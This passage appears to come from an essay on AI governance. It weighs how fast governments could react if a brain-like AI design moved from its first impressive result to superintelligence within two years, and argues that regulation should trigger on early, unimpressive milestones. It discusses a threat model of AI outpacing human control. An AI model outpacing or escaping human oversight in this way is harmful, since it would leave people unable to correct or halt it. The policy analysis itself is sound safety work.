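If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* raises the main objection to this approach. It mentions smaller steps that would leave governments able to halt AI research later, but advises against them because the danger may not become clearer before it is too late. Byrnes forecasts at most two years between a brain-like design's first impressive result and superintelligence. If that result came just after a yearly review, the next review would be 12 months away, and if the legislature then needed nine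 months to pass a law, the new rule would arrive 21 months after the result. A 30-day emergency power would be much faster, but still too slow if a single training run took the design all the way to superintelligence. The trigger for a brain-like design therefore has to be a result that still looks unimpressive, such as a program that learns as flexibly as a mouse.
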